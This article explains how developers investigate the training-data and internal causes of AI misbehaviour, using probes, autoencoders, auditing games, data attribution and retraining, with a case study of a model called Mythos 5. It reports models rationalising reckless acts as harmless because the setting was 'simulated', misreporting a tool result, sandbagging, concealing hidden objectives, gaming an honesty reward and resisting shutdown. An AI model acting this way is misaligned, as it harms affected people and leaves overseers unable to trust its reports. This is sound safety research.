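A probe looks for one thing, such as deception. To build one, researchers collect activations from text where they already know the answer, and fit a weight to each number in the activation. For a new activation *h*, a linear probe computes

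score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

and a high score means that the activation resembles the deceptive examples. The resemblance may be superficial. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that harmless habits such as overusing double negatives could set off deception probes.

A probe answers only the question its builders thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder needs no question in advance. It approximates an activation as a sum of learned directions,

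*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

in which almost all the strengths *f* are zero for any one word. The output is a short list of active directions, called features, each with a label that a person or another model wrote after looking at text that activates it. The label is a guess from examples and may be wrong. A missing feature proves little, because the autoencoder may never have learned a concept that was rare in its own training data.

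Probes and autoencoders only read activations. Steering changes them while the model runs, by adding a direction *v* at a chosen strength α:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Researchers often find the steering direction *v* by subtracting the activations for one kind of text from those for another, such as dishonest replies from honest ones. They can test whether the direction has any effect by steering the model and observing its behaviour, but steering can also produce behaviour that the model wouldn't otherwise show. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models steered towards honesty often admitted to misalignment they didn't have.

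### Descriptions in ordinary language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a few short paragraphs of prose. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic builds one from two copies of a model. The first copy, *V*, writes a description of the activation. The second, *R*, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the error

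‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

which *V* can do by putting more of what the activation contains into words.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true, and NLAs often invent details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, cited a source that wasn't in the text. The researchers trust broad themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring words. They also warn that *V*, as a full language model, might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, so covering every word becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens, and an agent's transcript can be hundreds of times longer.

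An NLA helped Anthropic trace one unplanned failure to its training. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Korean or another language. In five such transcripts, the NLA's descriptions referred to the eventual language well before the model wrote in it, and hardly ever to other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently treat the user as someone whose first language wasn't English. The researchers suspected faulty training examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in the original language, and they later found some. Only retraining without those examples would show how much they contributed, but this is a rare public case of an investigation tracing a strange reply to a specific flaw in the data.

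### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Model diffing compares two versions of a model, usually from before and after some stage of training. The investigator runs the same text through both versions and gets a list of features or words that changed. This gives the most direct evidence on whether training caused a failure, because it can show when a tendency appeared.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) uses a simple method to compare a model before and after later training. It averages the difference between the two versions' activations over the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages, then translates the result into words. If the words are about baking, the later training probably was too. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares output probabilities to find words that the later version favours even in text unrelated to its new behaviour. *Delta-Crosscoder*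 (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) learns a single set of features for both versions, giving priority to directions that change between them. In ten small test models, it isolated directions that caused the newly trained behaviour.

Those test models had each gone through a narrow round of extra training. Two saved versions of a commercial model may be separated by several weeks of changes, so a changed feature gives the investigator a period to search but doesn't identify the cause. The feature may also have already been present in the earlier version. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes how hard it is to establish that a feature found in the later version came from the later training.

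Diffing two versions of a model doesn't always require their weights. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that having a language model describe differences in the two versions' behaviour worked about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

### When a feature is not a cause

A feature may activate whenever a model misbehaves without contributing to the misbehaviour. It may represent the misbehaviour after other parts of the model have already determined it, or respond to something in the situation that also prompts the misbehaviour.

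*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tests this with models that answer true or false. It ranks the features active just before the answer by how heavily a probe relies on them and by how strongly they affect the answer. The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Switching off features that ranked high on both flipped the answer substantially more often than switching off the same number of features that only the probe relied on. Switching off the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

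Shah and colleagues define knowledge broadly, as anything a probe could read. This definition is awkward because a probe might show that Mythos 5 represented a server as real even if that representation had no effect on its decision.

Steering a feature or switching it off gives better evidence. But *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that an intervention can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary, because the model may normally produce it through a different mechanism. An investigator should therefore try adding the feature where the behaviour was absent and removing it where the behaviour occurred. Even if both work, they identify a cause inside this model but not which part of its training produced the feature.

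Timing can also help show whether a model planned to deceive. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the discrepancy, which looks like a lie about the tool. The NLA descriptions referred to deception only at the word where the model misreported the result, not before it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive. A separate method, which estimates each feature's effect on the output, suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool.

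### What the tools showed about Mythos 5

Anthropic applied two tools to the transcript of the PyPI incident to look for doubts that Mythos 5 hadn't written down. The first, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. The sentences that called the environment simulated contained no hedging, but signals for uncertain words such as "probably" and "perhaps" appeared at 11.6% of their token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. If the control was a fair match, about 70% of those signals would have appeared anyway.

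The second tool was an NLA. In 44 (19%) of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, the NLA's description of the model's internal state referred to something as real. For example, when the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page of the payment company Stripe, the NLA description referred to a real checkout page.

Unlike the first result, the 44 readings have no control, so it is hard to tell how many an NLA would produce for a model with no doubts. The checkout page was real, and the NLA may have inferred that on its own. Separate copies of Mythos 5 identified most of the tool outputs as real, and an NLA's writer also starts out as a copy of a language model. Running the same NLA on a transcript from a convincing simulated exercise would give some idea of the false-positive rate.

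Anthropic also ran the NLA on Mythos 5's answers to follow-up questions. Of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless and its environment simulated, 103 (4%) showed a stable "rationalization" signal, meaning one that covered at least ten tokens in at least three of five NLA samples. One description referred to "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic notes that this could be benign, because the NLA may have just described the text. The model was in fact arguing that its situation was simulated, and it would probably have continued the task.

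The internal research model gave a similar result. The signal appeared in 10 of the 210 answers where it ruled out attacking a real target but carried on with the task. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. That comparison doesn't rule out the benign reading, because when the model stops, its answer contains no argument for continuing that an NLA could describe. The comparison group may also have been very small. Only 15 other answers to that question said no, and if those were the whole group, there would be about a 48% chance, (200/210)¹⁵, of finding no signals at the same underlying rate.

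The NLA showed a consistent signal of rationalisation at one point in the research model's original reasoning, after the model had established that its internet access was real. Otherwise, the tools found no evidence that the model was hiding doubts or secretly believed its surroundings were real.

Anthropic considers the findings on Mythos 5 inconclusive by themselves and only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state, which seems about right. The findings are consistent with the model's contradictory answers, but they couldn't support a claim of deliberate deception without other evidence.

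### Auditing games

Nobody knows what Mythos 5 represented internally, so researchers can't use the incident to measure how accurate the tools are. Instead, they test the tools on models whose secret they already know.

Several of these tests build on an auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a hidden objective into a model, and four teams that hadn't been told the objective tried to find it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four succeeded.

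According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model's secret originated in synthetic training documents about a fake University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, the automated graders used in reinforcement learning. These included a liking for chocolate in recipes and, more harmfully, an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

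AI agents later played the same game. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were both key to winning. The researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might succeed less often on an unfamiliar model.

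Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then gave agents an NLA, and the agents could find the root cause without access to the training data, which earlier successes had depended on. Sparse autoencoders trained on generic text didn't reliably help. They had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate, but none for the idea of exploiting a grader.

The NLA had some advantages that might be missing in a real investigation. The researchers trained it at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained at a later layer revealed specific habits but not the objective behind them. Someone investigating a new failure wouldn't know which layer to choose.

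*AuditBench* is a broader test, with 56 models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent could use besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
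|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with a helper model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced openings to the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Summaries from an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools can work without reading activations. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the rate by almost four percentage points.

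Part of the problem was that agents failed to make use of the evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible coding problems by writing in the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. This was a useful clue, and a human expert might have made more of it, but the agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

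Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted behaviour, so an agent gets no credit for concluding that a model has none. Taylor and colleagues included models with no planted behaviour in a game at the UK AI Security Institute. One team trained five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests (sandbagging). The other team had to identify which ones. Using transcripts, prompts and deception probes, it classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly labelled all three normal models as sandbagging. When it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from random guessing.

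The probes correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the team had trouble trusting them because of their false alarms. The team's most useful method was to train a model on a single correct answer and see whether its scores rose. This training restored full performance in every sandbagging model, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging.

Auditors have done better when the model doesn't hide its misbehavior. In a blind test reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and cleared two benign ones, all within two hours. The agent's summary and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts, without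 looking at any activations.

### Planted and unplanned tendencies

A planted objective is easier to find than most of the problems an investigator will face. The auditors usually know that there is something to find, and the answer can be stated in one sentence. The training that planted it was also narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activity, which may make a planted objective easier to find than a tendency that emerged gradually from many sources. In the auditing game by Marks and colleagues, the model was also trained on documents describing its hidden objective, so its weights already contained a concept of that objective that a tool could detect.

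In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoders, NLAs and activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the open-weight model Gemma 3 was shown a short function for generating random numbers and misread it in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30. They gave AI agents the transcripts of many such cases and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of the three tools.

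None of the tools improved the agents' predictions, although the same kinds of tools had helped in games with planted behaviour. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The agents couldn't steer the models or edit the prompts themselves, so the study provides little evidence of how well the tools would work alongside experiments, which is how Anthropic uses them.

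Planting a behaviour can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace studied 19 versions of a small model with planted quirks and found that one simple white-box tool worked better on versions that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Overly aggressive training had damaged some of the others. A tool's success rate on planted behaviours may therefore be higher or lower than its success rate on real failures.

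The language-switching case shows that the tools can work on an unplanned failure. But that failure is easy to search for, since an investigator can look for the word "Russian" in the NLA descriptions and for Russian replies to English prompts in the training data. Mythos 5's recklessness is harder to search for because no similar keyword identifies it.

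## Searching the training data for a source

OpenAI had an easier search when its models began mentioning goblins often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and kept rising in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a rare public account of a developer tracing a quirk in a product to a particular reward.

At the time, ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as common per response with the personality as without it. OpenAI had requested playful language in the personality's system prompt, which explained part of the difference. OpenAI also compared attempts at the same task that did and didn't mention goblins or gremlins in its reinforcement learning records. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant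 to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the attempts with those words higher.

OpenAI had applied this reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without it. The company thinks the habit spread, helped by a feedback loop in which a model's answers are reused for training. Developers often do this in supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example answers. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

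The comparison within each task is the best evidence, because the task's topic can't explain the difference in scores. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the rise came from the reward. OpenAI has since removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of the training data, so a later model that doesn't mention goblins wouldn't show this either.

### Matching the text

The simplest search looks for a model's exact words in its training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The tool can search the training data because the institute publishes it. For one OLMo model, the tool covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

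OLMoTrace is fast because its developers sorted the data in advance. Their index lists every position in the data in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. A search can halve the list at each step, so it can find a place among 4.6 trillion positions in about 42 steps. From each point in a reply, the tool finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the data. It keeps the longest and most unusual passages and shows up to ten documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average reply.

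Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of a model's output. The model may have learned the phrase from other documents, or put it together without having seen it. Small changes can also hide the source. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), OLMoTrace did poorly on longer pieces of code after the researchers renamed the variables and functions, because each new name interrupted the match.

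Embedding search can find related texts even when the wording differs. It turns each text into a list of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings, and looks for the documents closest to the model's output. But it isn't always better than matching words. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study in which BM25, a standard keyword ranking method, beat embedding search at finding the examples that had taught a model new facts.

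### Anthropic's scan of training episodes

In the Mythos 5 incident, the investigators were looking for a way of reasoning, which neither kind of search suits. Anthropic instead used classifiers, in this case language models with written instructions on what to flag, to read episodes from reinforcement learning. Each episode is one attempt at a training task. The classifiers flagged an episode if the model attempting the task recognised a constraint, argued its way to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint.

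| Stage of RL | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| Midway | 2.5% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| Late | 2.6% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

These cases were mild, and Anthropic found nothing nearly as severe as the PyPI incident. In 42.1% of Mythos 5's flagged episodes, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check whether it had followed an instruction. In others, it invented an excuse to give up or guessed what the answer key said.

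The company also searched for the excuse used in that incident, that a reckless or dishonest act was acceptable because the surroundings were simulated. About 0.025% of Mythos 5's RL episodes contained it. These episodes were concentrated in a group of tasks where the model operated a website or application through its graphical interface. Some of these tasks were faulty, and the intended solution wasn't available. While trying to finish them, the model made up data, guessed large numbers of passwords and reset other accounts' passwords. In one episode, it paid for a ticket with a colleague's credit card, noting that this might be financial misuse but that it was in a sandbox anyway.

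Anthropic didn't name this as a cause, although it looks like a good candidate. The excuse became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, and the milder forms didn't increase either, so Anthropic saw no sign that training was consistently rewarding them. Mild biased reasoning was also about as common in the training of models that behaved much better. The mix of tasks had changed from model to model, which made comparisons difficult. In training, the model had also been right that the websites were simulated.

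Even the rate of the specific excuse doesn't match later behaviour very well. In the kinds of task where the excuse appeared, its rate late in training was 0.14% for Mythos 5 and 0.21% for Opus 5, yet Opus 5 did severe harm far less often in the capture-the-flag test. Mythos 5's rate was higher early in training, at 0.65%, but Anthropic's comparison includes no early figures for the other models.

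A rate that doesn't rise is only moderate evidence that training didn't reward the habit. The classifiers would miss a model that kept the habit but stopped writing the excuse down. Training could also have rewarded the excuse in a few faulty tasks while discouraging it elsewhere. Anthropic could run a more direct test, similar to OpenAI's comparison of goblin scores, by checking whether attempts that used the excuse scored higher than attempts that gave up on the same faulty task.

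### The influence function

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output, whether or not the example resembles the output. Its best-known tool, the influence function, estimates how the model would have changed if one example had been given slightly more weight in training.

Suppose that training finds the weights θ* that give the lowest average loss over *n* examples,

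*J*(θ) = [*L*(*z*₁, θ) + … + *L*(*z*ₙ, θ)] / *n*.

Giving an example *z* a little extra weight ε means minimising *J*(θ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) instead. At the new lowest point, the slopes of the two terms must cancel:

∇*J*(θ) + ε∇*L*(*z*, θ) = 0.

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of slopes with one entry per weight. At the old weights, the slope of *J* was zero. If the weights move by a small amount Δ, it becomes roughly *H*Δ, where *H*, the Hessian, records how quickly each slope changes as each weight changes. Substituting this and solving for Δ gives

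Δ ≈ −ε*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

So the example pushes the weights in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the inverse Hessian limits the movement in directions where the other examples would resist it strongly. To get the effect on some behaviour *f*, such as the probability of a harmful reply, we multiply by the gradient of *f*:

change in *f* ≈ −ε∇*f*(θ*)ᵀ*H*⁻¹∇*L*(*z*, θ*).

Setting ε = 1/*n* estimates the effect of adding a second copy of the example, and ε = −1/*n* the effect of removing it.

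A simple model has one weight, θ, which it outputs for every input. The training examples are the numbers 1, 2 and 6, and the loss on each example *z* is ½(θ − *z*)². The average, 3, minimizes the total loss. At that weight, the slope of the loss for the example 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, and the Hessian is 1. The formula therefore predicts that adding a second 6 will move the weight by −⅓ × 1 × (−3) = 1, to 4. Retraining on 1, 2, 6 and 6 gives 3.75. The formula gets the direction right but overshoots, because adding one example to three is a large change. With millions of examples, this particular error almost disappears.

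### Approximations for large models

The formula also introduces errors in large networks because it assumes that training reached a single lowest point. Developers usually stop earlier, and the loss may be flat or even curve downwards in some directions. Researchers usually replace *H* with an approximation *G* that has no negative curvature, and add a small constant λ to its diagonal so that the inverse (*G* + λ*I*)⁻¹ always exists.

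This changes what the formula estimates. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) explain in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the result approximates the effect of a little extra training on the example, with the model kept close to its finished state. An investigator wants to know how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the example. The two answers may be very different if the example mattered early in training by setting off other learning.

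The Hessian is also far too big, with a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, that is about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, these together have about two million entries instead of a trillion.

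That let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, up from a previous record of 300 million. They asked which training passages had most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a small model, the top passages only shared phrases with the reply. For the largest, the top passage came from a story in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. But the researchers could search only part of the training data, and they applied the method only to pretraining, although the assistant had also been fine-tuned.

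Newer methods need less computation. Some compress the gradients before comparing them, and the simplest ignore the Hessian and score each training example by how closely its gradient matches the output's. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train the model slightly towards an output and slightly away from it, and check which training examples' losses change. They still call attribution a fundamental open problem.

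### Whether the scores find the right data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested three influence methods on cases where the source was known. They trained small GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained some property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, to confirm that the models had learned it from those sentences. They then checked whether the methods ranked those sentences highly. On average, the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they often didn't contain the property itself.

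That isn't always a mistake, because a model can learn from indirect evidence. In earlier work by Misra and Mahowald, models still learned phrases like "a beautiful five days" from related constructions after the researchers removed every example. Other results are harder to explain this way. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data.

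Checking attribution scores by retraining the model takes a lot of compute, so the scores may go unchecked in a dispute. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours on this check. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. An investigator can guard against this by choosing the method before seeing any scores, or by reporting the results of several methods.

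### When the model makes its own data

The influence function assumes a fixed dataset, but in reinforcement learning the model produces the data during training. An attempt that earns a high reward changes the weights, which affects what the model tries next, so removing one early attempt would have altered the later ones.

Hu and Wu (2025) were the first to try attribution in this setting, in *A Snapshot of Influence*, but they covered only the latest batch of attempts. In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) extended it over several rounds of training. Their method follows an attempt's effect on the weights through later updates. It can also include the attempt's effect on what the model tries next, though leaving this out made almost no difference in their tests. In a simulated moon landing, they found attempts that looked harmful when judged by the next update but helped in the long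 run.

The researchers compared their scores with the results of retraining on two simulated robots. The correlations were about 0.19 and 0.22, where 1 would be perfect. These were higher than a simpler method's 0.06 and 0.14, but still very low for evidence about a particular failure. The scores are more useful for improving training. When the researchers used them to filter the data for a language model with 2.7 billion weights, the model learned to avoid toxic text more than three times as fast.

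*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution on a behaviour with a known cause. A small language model learned to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT", first from ten examples and then through bonus rewards early in RL. The best attribution methods identified the responsible part of training more than four times as well as chance, but so did ranking the training steps by gradient size, which ignores the behaviour. Among the steps that changed the model at all, every method did about as well as random guessing.

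Scoring individual attempts was no more reliable. Three training runs with identical settings gave conflicting results, and one result flipped when Nautiyal generated fresh attempts from the same saved model. Nautiyal needed fresh attempts because the training logs held only hashes, which are short codes computed from the text. A developer that keeps only hashes can't run a scan like Anthropic's afterwards.

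The model in this test had only 1.5 billion weights. The planted behaviour was also extremely easy to recognise, so the methods may well do worse on a behaviour like recklessness.

### Many small contributions

A search works best when a few examples are responsible. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a successful search. During preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, OLMo 2 7B began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. The researchers used probes to find the examples responsible, removed them and retrained the model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the top 30,000 examples eliminated 63% of the behaviour.

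Blank and colleagues then tried the same method on sycophancy. Removing 60,000 examples didn't reduce it, so they concluded that the behaviour was spread thinly through the data. Part of the cause may lie in other stages of training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive checkpoints of several open models and found that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning had already established much of it. Preference training often added little or nothing. An investigator who searched only the preference data could therefore easily miss a source in an earlier stage. This finding is still compatible with OpenAI's explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared suddenly after an update.

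*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports more discouraging results. It tested language-model raters, probes and EK-FAC, and for most behaviours none of them beat removing documents at random. For example, fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid" and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the documents, chosen by any of the methods, didn't make the model tell users "Your feelings are valid" less often. Training on a narrow part of the data, such as coding problems alone, also reproduced most of the assistant-like behaviours studied. If many parts of the data are each enough to teach a behaviour, it may have no particular source.

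The methods did work when the researchers mixed in data known to cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave badly in general. A language-model judge did best in this test, followed by probes.

The source may also be training data from much earlier than the data that triggered the behaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) identified internal features that become stronger in emergently misaligned models and can produce the bad behaviour when steered. They then searched a million web documents from an open pretraining collection for text linked to those features, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Nautiyal points out that this establishes a correlation, not a causal contribution. Stories about villains are also common, and ordinary models are trained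 on them too.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Every search for relevant content depends on the harmful examples having some visible connection to the behaviour. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, there is no visible connection. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They then removed everything except numbers from its output and trained a "student" model on what remained. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes said cats. A person or classifier reading the training data would have seen only lists such as "845, 778, 982".

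According to Nature Asia's report on the study's 2026 publication in *Nature*, the mechanism is unclear and the traits were simple. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is also fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. In the open-weight models they tested, the effect was strongest at an intermediate add-on size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in training and testing. In one case, a student trained to prefer wolves mentioned them in about 50% of its answers with the original prompt and 13% with no prompt.

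Subliminal learning is therefore a poor default explanation for a failure in a commercial model. But investigators can't rule it out, because Cloud and colleagues found it most reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service works.

Developers now train on a lot of text written by other models, and Mythos 5's pretraining data included some. If a trait might have come from such text, the most useful record is which model wrote each dataset and what prompt it was given. An investigator can then test that model for the trait directly, using the same prompt. This is much easier than finding the trait in the data, where it may be as hard to see as a preference for cats in a list of numbers.

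## Testing a cause by training again

An influence function estimates how a model would have turned out with different training data. A developer can test this more directly by changing the data and training the model again. Investigators can then put the retrained model in the same situation as the original and test it as often as they like.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR counts ablations among the tests that would help after an incident. An ablation repeats the training without some part of the data. Repeating the whole training of a commercial model is rarely affordable, so developers mostly use cheaper versions of the test. They can test saved checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, or train from one checkpoint with and without a single change and compare the results. They can also train a model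 on the suspected cause and see whether it starts to misbehave.

### Dating a behaviour

An investigator can measure checkpoints without any new training, by giving each one the same test and looking for the point where the failure rate rises. Outsiders can do this with OLMo 3 because its developer has published checkpoints from pretraining onwards, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) describes.

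*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) used four of the post-training checkpoints to date a weakness in how OLMo 3 judges sources. On a scale where zero means the model can't tell sound statistics from fabricated ones, OLMo 3 scored 0.02 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after the last round of reinforcement learning. Preference training and reinforcement learning therefore didn't create the weakness. Supervised fine-tuning may have created it, or the model may have had it since pretraining.

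Comparing only the first and last checkpoints can miss a temporary rise in a behaviour. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 models pursued instrumental goals, such as acquiring power or resources as a means to something else. In the 7-billion-weight model, this behaviour became more common early in RL and less common later. For the 32-billion-weight model, the researchers tested only the checkpoints before and after RL. They found a decrease, but two checkpoints can't show whether the behaviour first became more common.

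Anthropic has used checkpoints to undo a behaviour as well as to find out when it began. In February 2026, during the RL of Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also gaming a reward for honesty by adding excessive caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model learned these habits, and changed the training environments before continuing.

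Like model diffing, finding when a habit appeared during training only narrows the search for its cause. It can also point to the wrong stage if earlier training made the model more likely to pick up the habit.

### The two versions of Mythos 5

Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic built a few early alignment environments, which are RL tasks meant to teach a model when to stop. For example, Anthropic might make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then reward the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

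Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs, and this version did about as well as Mythos Preview. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazier. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

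Anthropic now calls removing the environments a mistake. It no longer thinks they were particularly responsible for the laziness, and believes leaving them out probably contributed to Mythos 5 being unusually misaligned.

The two versions are weak evidence for that conclusion because the released version also had an updated reward that penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. A model that has learned not to ask questions might also be less likely to check whether a system is in scope. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would need two more versions, one with both the environments and the new reward and one with neither.

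Anthropic also ran a branch experiment with a broader set of alignment environments, comparing Mythos 5 with a second branch from the same checkpoint midway through RL. A grader model scored both branches in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, using a scale from 1 (best) to 10.

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Shared checkpoint | 5.2 | 6 |
| Branch with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
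| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 | 4 |

The shared checkpoint had the worst score, so the bias was there before the branches separated. Further training reduced it in both branches, and reduced it more in the one with the extra environments. This suggests that the absence of these environments helps explain why so much bias remained in Mythos 5, but it doesn't explain where the bias came from. An omission can still be a cause in the counterfactual sense if including the environments would have made the failure much less likely.

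The effect of the release decision is harder to estimate. The branch had a broader set of environments than the few Anthropic had ready when it trained Mythos 5, so the 1.3-point difference may overstate the effect those few would have had. Anthropic says the two original versions showed similar behavior at slightly different rates.

The score is also a poor guide to severe harm, the behaviour that matters most. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 to 4.7 for biased reasoning, slightly worse than Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 did severe harm more than twice as often as either of them in the capture-the-flag test. Something besides this kind of bias must have made Mythos 5 more reckless, and a branch that reasons more fairly might still have that other cause. Running the capture-the-flag test on both branches would be more informative than comparing their bias scores.

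### Training a model to cheat

Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments had contributed to the summer's incidents. RL can reward a model for cheating if the task is impossible or its scoring is easy to exploit. To see how such rewards affect a model, Anthropic trained a variant of Opus 4.8 on 80 of its own RL environments. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model exploiting it in a real training run, or reviewers had found that a model could.

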